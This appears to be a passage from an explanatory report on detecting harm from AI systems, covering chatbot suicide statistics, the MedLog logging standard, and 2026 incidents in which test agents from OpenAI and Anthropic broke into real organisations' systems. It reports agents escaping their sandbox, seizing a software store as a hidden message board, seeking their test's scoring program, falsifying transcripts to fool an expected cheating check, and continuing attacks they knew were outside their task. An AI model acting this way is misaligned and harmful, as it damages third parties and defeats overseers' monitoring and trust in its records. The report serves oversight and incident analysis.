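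Reiter prefers trials with real patients and cites one in which 100 people used Google's AMIE system a few days before seeing a doctor. Physicians watched the sessions and could stop any that worried them. They stopped none, but in three cases they gave the patient extra safety information or corrected a minor error. With only 100 sessions, the true rate of stopped sessions could still be as high as about 3%, and nobody supervises people who ask a chatbot about their health at home.

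### How many deaths to expect without any effect

None of these studies is large enough to count deaths. In principle, though, analysts could compare deaths among a chatbot's users with the background rate, as vaccine specialists do with illnesses after vaccination. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If its users died at the world average rate and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, the expected number would be:

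1.2 billion × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 suicides a year

This is about 300 a day. To show harm, an analyst would have to find more deaths than that, by a margin too large to be chance. A rough rule is that the excess must be at least twice the square root of the expected number:

| Users whose outcomes are known | Expected suicides in a year | Smallest excess that stands out from chance |
|---|---|---|
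| 100,000 | 9 | 6 (67%) |
| 1 million | 90 | 19 (21%) |
| 10 million | 900 | 60 (7%) |
| 1.2 billion | 108,000 | 660 (0.6%) |

An analyst who knew every user's outcome could in theory detect 660 extra deaths a year, or about one for every 1.8 million users. In practice, uncertainty about the background rate would make an excess that small undetectable. If ChatGPT's users would have died at a rate of 10 per 100,000 without it, 120,000 deaths would be expected. An analyst who assumed a rate of 9 would expect only 108,000 and would attribute the other 12,000 to ChatGPT even if it had caused none. Adding more users would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct this error.

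Analysts could improve the estimate by matching users to their country's rates for their age and gender. But Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT didn't collect its users' gender, and users' stated ages may be wrong. With a background rate known only to within 10%, this method could detect only an excess of more than about 11,000 deaths a year.

It also measures only the net effect. If ChatGPT contributed to 2,000 suicides in a year and helped prevent 3,000, the total would be 1,000 lower than expected, and nobody could detect the 2,000 from that figure.

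Restricting the analysis to users who seem to be in danger makes the background rate harder to choose. If OpenAI's estimate still holds, 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.8 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the world average, 162 would die by suicide within a year. But people who write such messages must be at much higher risk than average. If their background rate were 500 per 100,000, about 9,000 would die with no contribution from ChatGPT, and an analyst who used the world average would attribute almost all of those deaths to ChatGPT. A sound comparison would need people in similar distress who did not use a chatbot, or who used a different one.

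All of this assumes that someone can count the observed deaths, which nobody can do at present.

### Linking chatbot logs to health records

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that companies should ideally monitor health outcomes as well as what their models produce. They say this is difficult because of privacy problems and because different organisations hold the data. The Sentinel network avoids much of this difficulty because insurers pay for both the drug and the hospital stay, so they have records of both. A chatbot study would have to combine records from organisations that have no reason to share them.

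Users would have to consent at the start, because researchers can't ask someone who has since died. Volunteers will differ from other users, but the operator has logs for everyone and can measure some of the differences. If 0.15% of all users but only 0.05% of volunteers show signs of suicidal planning, an analyst can count each such volunteer three times. This corrects only for differences that appear in the logs.

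The next problem is matching accounts to patients. A chatbot account may have only an e-mail address or phone number, while a health record has a name, a date of birth and perhaps a national identity number. Small matching errors matter when the outcome is rare. Among 1 million volunteers with 90 suicides in a year, wrongly matching one living volunteer in 10,000 to a suicide record would add 100 false deaths to the 90 real ones. If the matching instead missed a fifth of the real deaths, only 72 would remain, and the chatbot would seem to protect people. Asking volunteers for their health number when they sign up would be much safer than guessing from an e-mail address.

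Neither the chatbot operator nor the health service should hold the combined data, so that the operator does not see anyone's diagnosis and the health service does not see anyone's chats. An independent body, such as a university or a national statistics office, could receive hours of use and classifier labels from the operator and diagnoses and deaths from the health service, matched by coded identity numbers. Phang and colleagues already worked with labels and user numbers instead of text, so the operator's part is feasible. The independent body would still need some original conversations from volunteers to check the labels. It should also be free to publish results that the operator dislikes.

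Linked records would not correct for other differences between heavy and light users. The best remedy would be to randomly choose which volunteers get a new feature or safeguard first, then compare the two groups' later hospital admissions. Phang and colleagues think users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so volunteers would also have to agree to the experiment. Admissions are more common than suicides, so a study of them could be smaller.

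### MedLog, a log with a place for the outcome

Hospitals can connect AI use to outcomes more easily because they hold the patient's record and can log the AI system themselves. *A global log for medical AI* proposes a standard for these logs called MedLog. Under MedLog, the hospital's software creates a record each time a model runs, with nine fields: a header with the time and an identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's internal steps, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback.

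The hospital can add the outcome days later, because later entries include the first entry's identifier. Its staff might link an outcome to a model's advice because a doctor confirms the connection, or only because the outcome came soon after the advice, and the record can state how strong the link is. Drug safety specialists grade individual cases in a similar way.

The MedLog team tested the standard in four places. At the University Hospital of Bern, the team recorded an AI model that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing may soon fail. Over 114 days and 212 patients, 16.5% of the alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians.

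The team also used the records to find a fault in the model that bedside staff could not have noticed. The model's estimate of risk fell as a patient's last laboratory test got older, even for patients who got worse within the next eight hours. A log of the estimates alone would have shown only falling scores, so the team also needed to know which patients had deteriorated.

The largest test, in New York, covered 791,319 patients and a model that predicts who will attend an appointment. The model did worse in severe weather, which was easy to detect because the hospital soon knows whether a patient came. For treatment advice, however, the MedLog team accepts that the link between a recommendation and what happens next is often indirect, and that the relevant data may be elsewhere. In Bern, staff ordered more laboratory tests after alarms, but sicker patients would have had more tests anyway.

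None of the four systems was a chatbot for the public, and the test in Vietnam had only 15 patients. MedLog could cover a chatbot that a hospital gives its patients, since it can identify them by medical record number. It would not cover someone who asks ChatGPT at home what to use instead of table salt, unless they had agreed to link their ChatGPT account to a medical record.

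## Logs of AI agents that act on other systems

Hospitals that use MedLog have to add the outcome to the log later, because a doctor or patient acts on the AI system's advice after the model has finished running. An AI agent takes the action itself, through software tools, so its log already contains part of the outcome.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to cancel a hotel booking. The log contains the instructions he received, but the company cannot tell whether he followed them. If he asks an agent to cancel the booking, the log contains the command the agent sent to the hotel's website and the website's response, perhaps confirming a $180 refund. It may also contain the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working out what to do next.

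The response covers only what the other computer sent back. If the hotel's system also cancelled a stranger's room by mistake, the agent's log would look the same. If the agent put the hotel's guest list on a public web page, the log would record the upload, but not who copied the list or which guests later lost money to fraud.

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies had logs of nearly everything the agents did, so these incidents are a good test of whether keeping detailed records leads a company to notice harm.

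### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring had flagged the attack. The company used AI tools to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out in hours what the attacker had done and which credentials it had reached. It could not tell which model was responsible.

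The agents were OpenAI's. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI was testing a research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and believed it had cut them off from the internet. The agents got out on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

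OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before then:

| Date | Warning and response |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in an internal software store, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
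| 5 July | After the store crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led staff to stop the tests |

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

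On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not know that its own agents were involved. On 20 July, while following up the 19 July alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

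Hugging Face had recorded the damage but did not know who had caused it, and OpenAI had recorded the agents' commands but had not noticed the damage. Matching the two sets of records took less than a day and left little doubt about the cause. Because the same stolen credentials appeared in both, nobody needed a background rate, as they would to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

OpenAI's search began with its own alert. Hugging Face's announcement probably sped up the last step, because OpenAI knew by then that Hugging Face had been attacked and could ask the company about the credentials.

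### Anthropic's search of old tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest from April.

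In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside firm that hosted the tests had misunderstood each other, and it did. The three incidents involved different models, which behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs the model's reasoning recognised that the company was real, and the attack continued.
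- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them a security company's automatic scanner. Claude then used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

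In the second incident, the log recorded the consequence, but the model misread it. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model's reasoning treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. An investigator who relied on the model's own account would have concluded that nobody had been harmed.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the time it published its findings had not noticed the break-ins, so a system that relied on victims' reports would have received none from them. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but that attack was far larger.

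The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found it in a separate batch of transcripts while gathering material in August for the non-profit METR. Anthropic said that further analysis had found no other cases as serious.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude breaks into real systems when customers use it. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards in its public products and asked the models to attack something, and the tests had an unintended connection to the internet. Because of the missing batch, the original count was incomplete even for the tests.

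### Recording, searching and recognising

OpenAI also learned in August that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The four delays were:

| Incident | When it began | When the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents in the Medicare portal | June | August | 1 to 3 months |
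| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

A log reveals harm only if someone records the event, searches the record and recognises what it contains. Anthropic had recorded the April incidents but did not search for them until nearly three months later, when it found them in about a day. OpenAI had found part of the record by 27 June, and its staff understood that agents were using the software store as a message board, but they did not recognise this as a reason to stop.

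OpenAI's training logs also contained earlier signs that nobody had searched for. After the incident, the company reviewed millions of past runs and found that, in one training run for the research model, agents tried more often to explore forbidden parts of the computer system, and their unauthorised messages to each other became more serious. OpenAI could have done this review before the attack, although it would not have known exactly what to look for.

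One can read these incidents as a success for logging. Months after the attacks, Anthropic could still establish which model had attacked which company, and OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face attack gives most events to the minute. No collection of voluntary reports provides nearly as much detail. Long storage also mattered, because under a 30-day limit like the one for ordinary API text, Anthropic would have deleted the January and April transcripts before anyone searched them.

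The less flattering reading is that the companies learned little from their logs until something else prompted them to look. Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account contains no evidence to the contrary, and the company says real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

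The evidence is consistent with both readings, because the logs were excellent for investigating incidents but poor at alerting anyone to them. The same may be true of other developers' logs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. A company's lack of disclosures also doesn't suggest that it has had no incidents, since it may not have searched for them.

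### What the agents wrote

OpenAI let outsiders read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files.

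By one estimate, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The message board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They began assigning one another work and announcing vetoes, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to find out something useful for the rest.

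The transcripts contain text that the agents generated before each action, so the investigators could look for reasons that no outside report would contain. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about or access to the program that would score their test; 89 were seeking solutions or records of other attempts; and 21 were trying to help other agents. Many had more than one motive.

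The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another asked the board whether it should e-mail the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a different agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Such restraint was rare. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

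A complete log also allows comparisons that a collection of known cases does not. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. This is fairly good evidence that impossible tasks helped cause the behaviour, because the agents did not choose their tasks.

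### What the investigators could not settle

Wijk and colleagues measured how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was missing because agents' computing environments had restarted.

A more unusual problem is that the agents tried to alter the record. They wrongly believed that the test's scoring program would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler changes. Pharmacy records don't have this problem because drugs can't alter them, although patients sometimes leave things out of what they tell a doctor.

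OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate transcripts affected the logs available to its graders and monitors, but the investigators found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These findings may concern different runs or different copies of the logs. Anyone using agent logs as evidence would need to know which.

The agents' reasons for the attack are still partly in dispute. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI's report describes agents that were looking for the solutions. The investigators admit that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the classifier's labels in detail.

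The investigators also had far too much text to read, with transcripts often running to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they relied on AI agents to search it. These search agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not be sure that it never misled them.

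Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. METR has said that fully investigating such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Some consequences were not recorded in anything the investigators could have read. The agents' transcripts show that they uploaded some of Hugging Face's private data to public places, but not whether strangers downloaded it. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected its customers' or partners' data.

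### Changes in monitoring

OpenAI previously used AI monitors to read models' chains of thought mainly when its staff used models for coding. It has now extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every case in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts reach someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false.

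That rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff had an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI also says its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the company's report. A better test would be how the system handles an incident nobody has seen before.

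Monitoring of this kind has the same trouble with rare events as counts of chatbot users in crisis, though on a more manageable scale. If a monitor had flagged all six break-ins that Anthropic first found and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the company's other test runs, staff would have had to check about 147 transcripts, which is feasible. At the same error rate, a system that watches a million runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms, which would take staff 500 hours to check at half an hour each. A company would then be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging a run, and might miss the next real case.

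Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company had changed since. It also mentions another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The model was intentionally given internet access for that test. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists changes to containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and the transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

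Reading chains of thought may not be enough. Early in the Mythos 5 incident, the model correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. In its letter, Casar's office therefore asks for evidence from outside the transcripts. Network records could provide this, because they show which computers an agent contacted regardless of what the model wrote. Anthropic accepts that it and its testing partner could have reviewed these records more thoroughly.

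Anthropic has also said that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. It has added new tests, including one that is deliberately misconfigured and has no permitted solution.

METR is investigating the Anthropic incidents too, with more freedom than the investigators had at OpenAI. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could therefore look for similar behaviour in runs that nobody has yet identified as incidents.
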